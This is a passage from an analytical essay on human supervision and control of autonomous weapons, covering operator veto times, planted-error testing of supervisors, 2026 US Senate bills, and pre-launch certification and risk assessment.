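Uncertainty displays help operators understand a system, and Puscas cites research in which information about a system's uncertainty improved people's performance, including when they had to take over from it. A probability can still be hard to use, because the operator also needs a threshold for acting on it. Suppose the screen gives an 87 percent probability that an object is a legitimate target and, as in an earlier example, a wrongful attack is 50 times as bad as a needless veto. The operator should then stop any attack with more than a 1 in 51 chance of being wrong, or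 about 2 percent, so 87 percent is far too low, although it sounds high. Once somebody has set the threshold, the software could apply it and hold fire by itself.

Puscas warns that explanations of the software's reasoning can overwhelm operators, reinforce a wrong idea of how the system works, or persuade people who ought to check further. Reading an explanation during a 12-second countdown also uses up time the operator has to veto.

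Even after an accident, it can be hard to tell which remedy would have prevented it. Puscas blames the Vincennes disaster partly on a display that made the airliner seem to descend towards the ship, and partly on the crew's excessive trust in the Aegis system. Kahn and colleagues say the crew instead rejected the system's correct identification. A clearer display might have helped in either case, but training the crew to doubt the machine would have helped only if Puscas is right.

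### Changing what happens when nobody acts

A minimum decision time gives an attentive operator a chance to complete all four steps, but it doesn't help one who isn't looking. The steps took 18 seconds in the earlier time budget, so a rule might require the battery to wait at least that long before launching. A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour would get 900 metres closer in that time, which the airfield could probably accept. A missile flying at a kilometre a second would get 18 kilometres closer, which a ship could not accept.

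If the operator must approve each launch, instead of only being able to veto it, the battery cannot launch anything while the operator is away. But the airfield is then undefended, and operators who are present approve launches routinely, without a proper look. The Patriot accidents do not show which arrangement is safer, because accounts differ on whether the crews had a veto or had to approve each launch.

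Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a House bill from July that would make every intentionally lethal use of an autonomous weapon subject to "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". Because of the "or", a person watching with a veto might be enough. A stricter clause would require commanders, for five years, to verify AI-generated targets against a source that does not use AI. Such a source would be less likely to share the software's mistakes, so the check could catch errors that an operator watching the software's screen would miss. The check would also slow attacks, and the bill exempts missile defence.

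A hold-fire default is a compromise between approval and veto. The battery would stay in automatic mode only while its operator kept responding, for example by pressing a key every ten minutes. Otherwise it would hold fire and sound an alarm. An operator who slept for half an hour, as one person did in the first MIT experiment, would leave the battery running unsupervised for at most ten minutes. But people can press a key out of habit. Eye tracking would be harder to fool, and researchers have used it to measure mental workload in simulated air traffic control. Puscas calls military uses of such data largely exploratory, though, and an operator can look straight at a track without recognising it.

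Senator Adam Schiff's U.S. Senate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), would require a similar default when communications fail. An uncrewed weapon that lost contact with its operator could not select and attack new targets by itself. The bill has no such rule for an operator who is connected but asleep, although the weapon is just as unsupervised.

### Practice, planted errors and records

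Training can help crews notice, understand and decide. A US Army psychologist quoted by Puscas calls an automated system with a poorly trained crew "a de facto fully automated system". Crews need to learn where the weapon is weakest, but one expert told Puscas that engineers tend to highlight where it works best. A weapon that keeps learning may also develop new weaknesses after the crew's training ends. Even carefully selected and trained people make more errors the longer they spend on repetitive supervision. Shorter watches and crew rotation address this directly, since a half-hour break fully restored the performance of Mackworth's observers, but both measures require more trained people.

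Instructors could also plant errors. They might put a simulated helicopter on the battery's screen, mislabel it as hostile, disable the launcher for that track, and see whether the operator objects. Planted targets have reduced misses in visual search, though perhaps no more than adding a second screener would.

Planted errors can also lead to more needless vetoes, because they make errors seem more common than they are. In the earlier example, an ideal supervisor who expects an error in every thousand attacks catches 60 percent of errors and stops 0.7 percent of correct attacks, while one who expects an error in every hundred catches 86 percent and stops 5 percent. If planted errors move a supervisor from the first expectation to the second while real errors stay at one in a thousand, then in every thousand attacks the supervisor makes 43 more needless vetoes and prevents 0.26 more wrongful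 attacks. That is about 165 extra needless vetoes for each additional wrongful attack prevented. The example treats a wrongful attack as only 50 times as bad as a needless veto, so this training would do more harm than good.

The training is more promising if it improves attention instead of just making people suspicious. Dewis and colleagues attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention, so attention has room to improve. To know which effect the training had, an armed force would have to count needless vetoes as well as caught errors.

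Records help reviewers work out why an operator's veto failed, though they cannot fix a veto that is already failing. A log of launches and vetoes is not enough, because it cannot distinguish an operator who agreed with the software from one who was asleep. The log would also need to show what was on the screen and how the operator responded to planted errors. Keeping such records may also lead operators who expect an investigation to follow the software, because that is easier to defend. Puscas worries that if software could fully explain its outputs, all the blame for a mistake might fall on the operator.

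### The Kelly bill, clause by clause

The *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (S. 4682), which Senator Mark Kelly introduced in the U.S. Senate on 4 June 2026, would turn several of these remedies into law. It would require the Pentagon to design and use autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. An asterisk in the table marks the clauses that apply only "when appropriate given system design".

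| Clause | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision* | Operators can supervise the weapon during a mission | Whether they are paying attention |
| Intervention* | Commanders or operators can intervene or stop the use of force | How much time they have |
| Fail-safes* | People can take manual control when the system is jammed, deceived or under attack | What the weapon does until someone takes over |
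| Information | Operators get enough information on the weapon's status and decision logic to oversee it | Whether they can absorb it during a countdown |
| Records | The system keeps target data, decision logic and operator actions for later review | Whether an operator who did nothing was watching |
| Training | Crews train rigorously, take regular tests in identifying targets manually, and retrain after software updates | Whether the tests include rare machine errors |
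| Benchmarks | The Pentagon's testing director publishes standards within 18 months, including for human–machine team performance | What score is good enough |

The qualifier "when appropriate given system design" also appears in the bill's definition of ultimate human responsibility. It has a sensible purpose, since operators cannot recall some missiles after launch and an unqualified duty to supervise might outlaw them. But it makes the duty depend on the manufacturer's design choices. A manufacturer could leave out the data link to save money and then argue that supervision is not appropriate for a missile without one. The bill could avoid this by basing the exception on the weapon's mission and the danger to civilians. All the design requirements, including those on information and records, also apply only "to the maximum extent practicable".

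The benchmark for team performance may show little about how well the human supervises. Suppose one battery makes 2 errors in 1,000 attacks and its supervisor catches neither, while another makes 10 and its supervisor stops 8. Each team makes 2 wrongful attacks. Rating them equally is fair if the only aim is to prevent harm, but a standard for supervision would have to report the supervisor's contribution separately. Kelly's bill also does not explicitly make these benchmarks a condition of approval. Before fielding a weapon that can attack "without human supervision", the testing director must certify that it allows for ultimate human responsibility and meets the Pentagon's reliability standards. The wording leaves unclear whether a battery that normally has a supervisor needs this certificate.

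Under a further clause, nothing in the bill prohibits weapons designed to intercept incoming threats if human supervision "remains part of the operational design". The airfield battery could meet that condition with a bored operator who has four seconds to veto. The bill sets no minimum decision time and does not require a hold-fire default, planted errors or operator approval in place of a veto.

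Two other provisions would be more useful than they seem. One would let operators report concerns about a weapon's reliability or interface without fear of reprisal. The other would require the Pentagon to collect reports of near misses, including cases in which a weapon selected a wrong target but did not attack it. Those reports would show which errors supervisors caught and how much time they had left.

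### What the Senate committee adopted

The Senate Armed Services Committee included parts of Kelly's bill in its version of the annual defence bill, which it approved by 18 votes to 9, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC’s $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones*. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the committee mostly followed a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed but added substantial parts of Kelly's.

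The committee's text combines Kelly's "ultimate human responsibility" with the Pentagon's existing standard of appropriate human judgment. It would require weapons to allow supervision and intervention, have fail-safes for manual control, give operators adequate monitoring data, and keep records of how they select targets. It would also write the Pentagon's review process into law and create a repository for incidents and near misses. Liang's summary of these requirements does not mention the qualifier about system design, but a summary this short could easily have left it out.

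The U.S. Senate's Coons–Reed bill (2026) would require operators to keep the ability to "detect and avoid" unintended behaviour, as well as a means of deactivating the system. An abort button alone would not satisfy this requirement, because a person has to be vigilant enough to notice the problem before pressing it.

The committee's text urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI. The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that autonomous weapons work as expected, but the administration's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds, Liang reports. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that the text does not address the waiver in Directive 3000.09, so it is unclear whether officials could still skip the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The House committee's less detailed version tells the Pentagon to update its policy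 within a year and to identify who is responsible for authorising, supervising and stopping the use of force.

None of this appears to have become law by early December 2026. On 14 July the Senate voted 50 to 46 on a motion to move towards debating the defence bill, but the motion needed more votes to pass, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a budget summary from around mid-November, still cites the bill by its Senate number, S. 4784.

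### Testing a supervisor

A law could instead set a standard for what supervisors achieve, such as stopping at least 95 percent of a weapon's errors. Testers could check this with planted errors. If a supervisor's true rate were exactly 95 percent, the chance of stopping every error in *n* independent trials would be 0.95ⁿ, which is about 4.8 percent for 59 trials. A supervisor who stops 59 planted errors without a miss has therefore shown, with 95 percent confidence, a rate of at least 95 percent on such errors. If the testers allow one miss, they need 93 trials. To show a rate of 99 percent with no misses, they would need 299 trials.

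A supervisor who catches 99 percent of errors has only about a 55 percent chance of passing a test that requires 59 trials without a miss, so testers would need longer tests that allow some misses.

An operator who vetoed everything would also pass, so the standard needs a limit on needless vetoes. The alert operator in the earlier signal-detection example stopped 85 percent of wrong launches and 5 percent of correct ones. If that operator vetoed on weaker evidence to stop 95 percent of wrong launches, needless vetoes would rise to about 15 percent of correct ones. Stopping 95 percent of wrong launches without more needless vetoes would require a better display or a more skilled operator.

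The trials also have to be independent. Testing one operator with fifty-nine planted errors in one afternoon mostly measures how that person performed that afternoon, and someone who dozes off may miss several in a row. If the errors are all versions of the same software fault, the trials show little about whether operators would catch other faults. The trials would have to cover different operators, hours and kinds of error, and the result would describe the crews as a group without certifying any one person.

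Announced trials overstate how well the same people perform in the field. Operators who know a test is under way expect errors, look for them, and know someone is watching. A short trial also leaves out the dull hours before a real error. Even describing a machine as still in testing may make people more careful, as it seems to have done with the West Point cadets.

Errors are usually too common in trials as well. If half of the engagements contain an error, testers need 118 engagements to get 59 errors. At a realistic rate of one in a hundred, they need 5,900, or nearly 200 shifts of 30 engagements each. But people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so a supervisor could do well in the shorter test and still miss many errors on duty.

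Planting unannounced errors during ordinary shifts would give a more realistic result. With one per shift, a battery would complete 59 trials in 59 shifts. Errors would still be more common than usual, at about one in 30 engagements, but if the crew's superiors kept planting them for as long as the weapon was in service, the test would match working conditions. However, an operator might dismiss a real emergency as another test, or a fault in the test software might launch a real missile. Testers could avoid both risks by using a simulator, but the operators would then know that it was a test.

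### A supervisor in name only

The main objection to stricter rules is that armed forces could follow all of them and still have a supervisor who stops nothing. A battery could have an abort button, a clear display, a certified operator and complete records, but the operator would still have only four seconds to act or would have stopped watching an hour earlier. One of the experts in Puscas's report calls a system "fully autonomous by neglect" when its operators lack the training to override it, and complete records would make such neglect harder to see.

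The objection is strong against rules like those in Kelly's bill, which mostly specify equipment, information and training. It is weaker against a standard based on unannounced trials, because a supervisor in name only would fail them. Failing would also need a consequence, the simplest being to treat the weapon as unsupervised until its crew passes. Commanders could then use it only where it would be lawful without supervision, which would give them a reason to care whether supervision worked.

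Armed forces could still cheat by warning crews or planting easy errors, so the testers should not answer to the unit or the manufacturer. Even honest testers can plant only the errors they think of, and the next real error may be different. Reports of near misses would help them keep the tests up to date, but only for errors that somebody noticed.

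## Whether control should be judged before launch instead

States could also stop using real-time supervision as the test of control. On this view, people control a weapon by deciding before launch whether it works well enough, what it may attack, where, and for how long. Supporters of this view reject premise 2 of the argument for a ban, that real-time supervision is the means of stopping wrongful attacks, but they have to show that decisions made before launch can stop those attacks instead.

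### Certifying the weapon

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, led the MIT drone experiments. In her 2019 essay *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, she proposes replacing meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification".

She complains that "meaningful human control" has no settled meaning. It could mean only that a person launches the weapon, perhaps from 4,000 miles away. It could also mean that a person watches the weapon until impact and can abort, but she thinks people are likely to do this badly. Even someone paying perfect attention takes about half a second to see a problem and react, and under time pressure people tend to overlook relevant evidence.

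Her example of human error is a 1994 accident that involved no autonomous weapon. That April, American F-15 pilots patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. A controller on a radar plane had let the helicopters into the zone, but a colleague on the same plane who was talking to the fighters did not know this. One investigation counted 130 human errors behind the accident.

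Cummings distinguishes automated systems, which apply clear, repeatable rules to unambiguous data, from autonomous ones, which have to interpret an unstructured world and choose between options under uncertainty. Many systems fall in between. Her definition of autonomy is narrower than the usual one for weapons, and she considers the Patriot and Israel's Iron Dome mainly automated. By her definitions, the airfield battery would be automated if it fired at everything within set limits of size and speed, and closer to autonomous if it used machine learning to tell drones from helicopters. Engineers can check a set of rules, but it is much harder to predict what learned software will do.

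She wants people to certify both the target and the weapon:

- **The target.** Senior decision-makers certify that the target is legitimate, and under what conditions, following the law of armed conflict.
- **The weapon.** Its makers and buyers prove that it identifies and attacks such targets better than people would in similar circumstances. It must also respond better to unexpected events, obey the rules of engagement and resist hacking.

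In her view, the Tomahawk cruise missile already passes the test when used against buildings, bridges and other fixed, well-mapped targets. It navigates by comparing what its sensors detect with stored images, without machine learning. A pilot attacking the same building would not have chosen the target either, and would be busy avoiding enemy missiles. In 2019 she thought weapons relying on machine learning to recognise moving targets would fail the test, because image software misidentified vehicles in unusual positions, such as a bus on its side. But she argues that if such weapons ever outperformed people, armed forces would be obliged to use them.

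Cummings would make manufacturers and the military branches that buy from them responsible for certifying weapons to international standards that do not yet exist. She would also end US manufacturers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents. This would give manufacturers a reason to be careful, but they would still be judging their own products. Senator Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), gives the job to the Pentagon's testing director instead. It also requires an independent team to try to manipulate the weapon under realistic conditions.

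Another Senate bill, which Elissa Slotkin introduced in March 2026, comes close to the better-than-human test. According to congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026), the bill would let officials use certain waivers only with evidence that AI makes errors no more often than people do.

Such a comparison needs a measured human error rate, which would have to come from the research that Trabucco and Heller called for. By the earlier calculation for testing supervisors, a weapon would need 299 trials without an error to show that it errs less often than soldiers who attack wrongly once in a hundred times, and 2,995 if the soldiers do so once in a thousand times.

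A strict certification rule can work as a temporary ban. Cummings, in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, wants to keep generative AI out of weapons until researchers can predict when it will make things up and have developed a science of testing it. Many of the test results she cites come from GPT-4, which current models far outperform, but better average scores do not meet her condition because she wants engineers to be able to predict the errors.

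### Control through settings

The philosopher Nathan Wood argues that people can control a weapon that nobody is watching. He borrows a distinction between the policy loop, in which people set the rules that a weapon follows, and the firing loop, in which the weapon applies them. He thinks meaningful control requires a person only in the policy loop.

That person can restrict the weapon in several ways. Its hardware sets hard limits, since a weapon with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. Its users then choose where and when to use it, as in the earlier example of keeping an anti-tank weapon away from bulldozers. They can also set how confident the software must be before the weapon attacks, or switch off a sensor that does not suit the terrain. If a soldier decides to destroy every armoured vehicle in one map square and sends a weapon that can do this, Wood regards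 each strike as carrying out the soldier's decision.

Wood calls such a weapon "will-extending". A system is "will-offloading" if its users let it decide for them, as can happen when officers defer to software that recommends targets. He therefore thinks an officer who approves every strike may have less control than one who plans carefully and launches a weapon that nobody can recall. The experiments on automation bias support his doubt about the officer who approves every strike. But commanders can also defer to software when they plan, for example by accepting its suggested search area without checking it.

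Wood assumes that users act in good faith and that the weapon does not keep learning during use. He also requires users to be competent, meaning they can reasonably foresee what the weapon will do and know how to limit it.

Wood's idea of control is still very broad. He says someone who fires a gun blindly into the air has meaningful control of the gun but uses it negligently. By that reasoning, a commander who runs the battery all day beside a flight path may also have meaningful control. Wood's argument can show that an unsupervised weapon need not be out of control, but showing that a particular launch is careful or lawful requires a further judgement.

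Wood's position is also closer to his opponents' than it first appears. Writing for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Roff says that the early case for meaningful human control concerned all the processes and rules through which people manage war, and did not demand physical control over a weapon. The two sides still disagree mostly about whether someone or something must be able to intervene after launch.

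### Control across an organisation

In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, Ekelhof (2018) looks beyond the person who launches the weapon, drawing on military exercises, courses and conversations with more than fifty practitioners.

NATO divides targeting into six phases. Before the first phase begins, political leaders set the campaign's aims and approve broad sets of targets. The commander turns those aims into military tasks. Staff then analyse possible targets, check that they are valid and rank them by priority, and specialists match each target with a suitable weapon or other means. The later phases assign forces, carry out the mission and assess the result. By one estimate, intelligence staff do 85 to 90 percent of the work.

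In a 2018 post on the ICRC's blog, which does not represent the organisation's position, Ekelhof describes an F-16 pilot who bombs a military compound on a cloudy, rainy night. The pilot receives a target package with a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of civilian harm, recommended weapons, an aim point and a weather forecast. The pilot flies to where the satellite-guided bomb can reach the target, and a computer suggests when to release it. The pilot presses the switch, probably without seeing the compound, and makes no legal assessment of the attack.

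This pilot resembles the person in Article 36's example who presses a button when a light comes on, but the mission is routine. Ekelhof concludes that it is better to ask whether the military organisation controls the important targeting decisions.

The comparison with autonomous weapons is imperfect because officers approved this particular compound, while an autonomous weapon selects a target from a general class. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, argues that such weapons can still be lawful in many situations if a state follows similar steps and people decide when and how to use them given the conditions at the time.

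Spreading control among many people gives them more chances to catch a mistake, but Ekelhof warns that each decision limits later choices. If an analyst wrongly labels a building as a barracks, everyone afterwards may work carefully but still rely on that label. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* treats the spread of agency between people and machines as a fundamental operational, ethical and legal challenge that is not straightforward to solve.

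### A loitering weapon that nobody watches

Suppose a commander wants to destroy a mobile air-defence radar before a raid. A loitering weapon similar to the Harpy will search a valley 10 kilometres square for 40 minutes, starting at 2 a.m. It attacks only signals that match one model of military radar, avoids marked zones around a hospital and two villages, and disables itself if it finds nothing. After launch, nobody can watch it or call it back.

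The F-16's target package covers one building at roughly one time, but the loitering weapon's commander needs information that holds for every place and minute the weapon might strike. The table shows a version of the package adapted to what the commander must know for the launch to be a controlled decision.

| F-16 target package | What the loitering weapon's commander must know |
|---|---|
| Description of the compound | Which radars the weapon attacks, and which civilian or friendly ones it could mistake for them |
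| Coordinates | The limits of the search area, and who will be inside it |
| Estimate of harm to civilians | The likely harm if the radar is in the worst place the weapon can reach |
| Recommended weapons | How often this weapon makes errors, and in what conditions testers measured them |
| Aim point | What the software must detect before it attacks, and which places it must avoid |
| Weather forecast | Whether weather, terrain or jamming will differ from the test conditions |
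| No equivalent | How old the intelligence is, and how quickly the situation changes |
| No equivalent | What ends the search, and what happens if the shut-off fails |

The commander must also judge whether destroying the radar is worth the expected harm. The law of armed conflict already requires much of this. Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control Anyway?* points out that the law requires information about the area, the target and the weapon's effects, so demanding it in the name of meaningful human control adds little. One advantage is that military lawyers would be applying rules they already know.

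The age of the intelligence is easy to overlook. Suppose the radar moves at random, on average once every 10 hours. It was at a safe site when a drone last photographed it, but one in five of the sites it might move to is so close to unmarked homes that an attack there would be unlawful. The chance that it is at such a site when the search ends is

risk = 0.2 × [1 − exp(−(*a* + *w*) / 10)]

Here *a* is the age of the photographs at launch and *w* is the length of the search, both in hours, and exp is the exponential function.

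| Age of photographs | Length of search | Chance that the radar has moved | Chance that it is near homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 40 minutes | 6.4% | 1.3% |
| 3 hours | 40 minutes | 31% | 6.1% |
| 3 hours | 20 minutes | 28% | 5.7% |
| New | 9 hours | 59% | 12% |

When the photographs are three hours old, taking new ones reduces the risk by almost four-fifths, while halving the search time barely reduces it. A rule that limited only the weapon's flight time would not address the age of the photographs.

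### Changes, unfamiliar conditions and bad certificates

Circumstances can still change after launch. Wood replies that they can change even while a bullet is in the air, and that users should take more precautions as the time between launch and impact grows. But that time is about a second for a bullet and nine hours for a Harpy. In the example, a commander with new photographs and a short search could reasonably accept the remaining risk if the radar were important enough. Accepting the risk of a nine-hour search would be much harder to justify. Judging control before launch can therefore rule out a long search, and doing so doesn't require a supervisor.

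Failures outside the test conditions are a harder problem. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, Cummings (2026) sorts California's 2023 self-driving car crashes by cause. Half may have happened because the car braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, and a third involved unexpected actions by other road users. Missed objects caused 10 percent and poor planning 7 percent. Designers had anticipated only the last two causes, so the other 83 percent of crashes were of kinds that emerged on real roads.

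These shares are rough, and they do not show how often the cars crash. By Cummings's estimate elsewhere, imaginary obstacles cause twice as many crashes as missed objects, while in the California figures they cause five times as many. But even a much smaller share of unforeseen failures would be a problem for a certificate based on foreseen ones.

Wood's exclusion of weapons that learn in the field does not solve this, because software that never changes can still be used in situations it was not tested for. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and Its Applications* lists poor reliability in unfamiliar environments among the new risks of AI-powered weapons. Enemies also have good reason to make the environment unfamiliar, for example with decoys. Commanders can limit a weapon to conditions that resemble its tests, but this may rule out most of a fast-changing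 battlefield.

Cummings wants governments to build physical test ranges, because simulations contain only what their designers thought of. She accepts that learned systems mature through exposure to the real world. Self-driving cars got that exposure by putting the public at risk, and she thinks nobody could justify doing the same with weapons. Testing on a range should reveal more failures than simulation does, though not as many as use in war would.

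The people who approve weapons and targets make mistakes too. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists and injuring more than 20 people. The intended target was a supply warehouse about 500 yards away. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* recounts that the CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and that the reviewers failed to notice. Judgement before launch should work best for planned attacks on fixed targets, like this one.

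Certifiers also face pressure to approve weapons quickly. Cummings reports that the US government has significantly reduced its workforce for testing AI. The Pentagon has meanwhile requested $55 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, up from $225 million a year earlier, so an official who withheld a certificate could delay a very expensive programme. A speaker quoted in The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War* said the Pentagon was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions faster than Directive 3000.09 was designed to handle.

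A bad certificate can also do more damage than a drowsy operator, because it affects every copy of the weapon, while the operator endangers people around one battery. But mistakes made before launch, though they may be no rarer than an operator's, are easier to find and correct, because certifiers have months to check their work and leave documents that others can examine. Investigators could trace the embassy error to its source, whereas an operator's lapse may leave no record.

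### Losing the last chance to stop

If nobody watches a weapon after launch, there is one less chance to catch a mistake that planning and testing missed. Some weapons send back pictures until impact, which gives a pilot a few seconds to change the aim point or steer away. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* describes this as another possible meaning of human control, but Cummings doubts that people under such pressure can exercise that control well.

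The two accidents she cites support that doubt only in part. Over Iraq, the pilots could have held their fire but did not recognise the helicopters. Over Belgrade, a last look would probably not have revealed the mistake, because the crew expected to see a building and would have seen one. In other cases the evidence is obvious at the last moment, such as a school bus beside the radar, and even an unreliable supervisor might prevent the attack.

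Cummings suggests that a future weapon might make the last check itself, by detecting a child in the final seconds and diverting to a less harmful place. This would be faster than a human veto. But the check would have to be certified separately, and software that had misidentified the target might also miss the child.

### Keeping the supervisor without relying on one

A commander can keep a supervisor for these cases without counting the supervision as a reason to judge an attack lawful.

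Suppose the loitering weapon does have a video link, and the commander's lawyer will accept at most a 2 percent risk of a strike near homes. (The law sets no such figure.) With three-hour-old photographs, the risk is 6.1 percent. If planners assume that an operator will stop 80 percent of such strikes, the risk falls to 1.2 percent and the lawyer approves the launch. If the operator actually stops only 24 percent, like the inattentive supervisor in an earlier example, the true risk is 4.7 percent.

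Under the mixed position, the lawyer judges the plan without counting on the operator, so the commander has to get new photographs. The photographs lower the risk to 1.3 percent, and the same inattentive operator then lowers it to about 1.0 percent. Nobody has approved a dangerous plan by overestimating what the operator can do.

This applies the same test as the narrow ban discussed earlier, which is whether the use would be lawful if nobody watched. It also adds a duty to keep supervising where supervision helps. The ICRC similarly wants commanders to judge every possible strike beforehand, and wants supervision as far as feasible. Cummings now recommends combining certification with "meaningful human oversight", although she writes in the same paper that weapons move too fast for people to oversee directly. The two statements are compatible if she means oversight of slower weapons or of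 the wider operation.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) also combines the two approaches. It recommends certifying AI systems that the military buys and giving a human at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal attack, with exceptions for urgent defence. Five seconds might allow an operator to stop an obvious mistake, but the full veto in the earlier time budget took 18 seconds, so a lawyer should not treat that window as grounds for approving an attack.

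Current US policy lets operator-supervised defensive weapons skip the senior review. This is nearly the opposite of the mixed position, under which the airfield battery would need the same review whether or not anyone sat at the screen.

As with the narrow ban, a state could exempt operators with a proven record of catching errors. But it would then be relying on better design and training, and it would face all the difficulties of testing a supervisor.

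Armed forces might also stop paying for supervisors who do not help them get a weapon approved. Operators and data links cost money, and an enemy can jam or hack a link. A separate duty to supervise would have to allow for the expense and the risk. It would clearly cover the airfield battery, which can have an operator close by, but might not cover a loitering weapon whose link an enemy could use to take it over.
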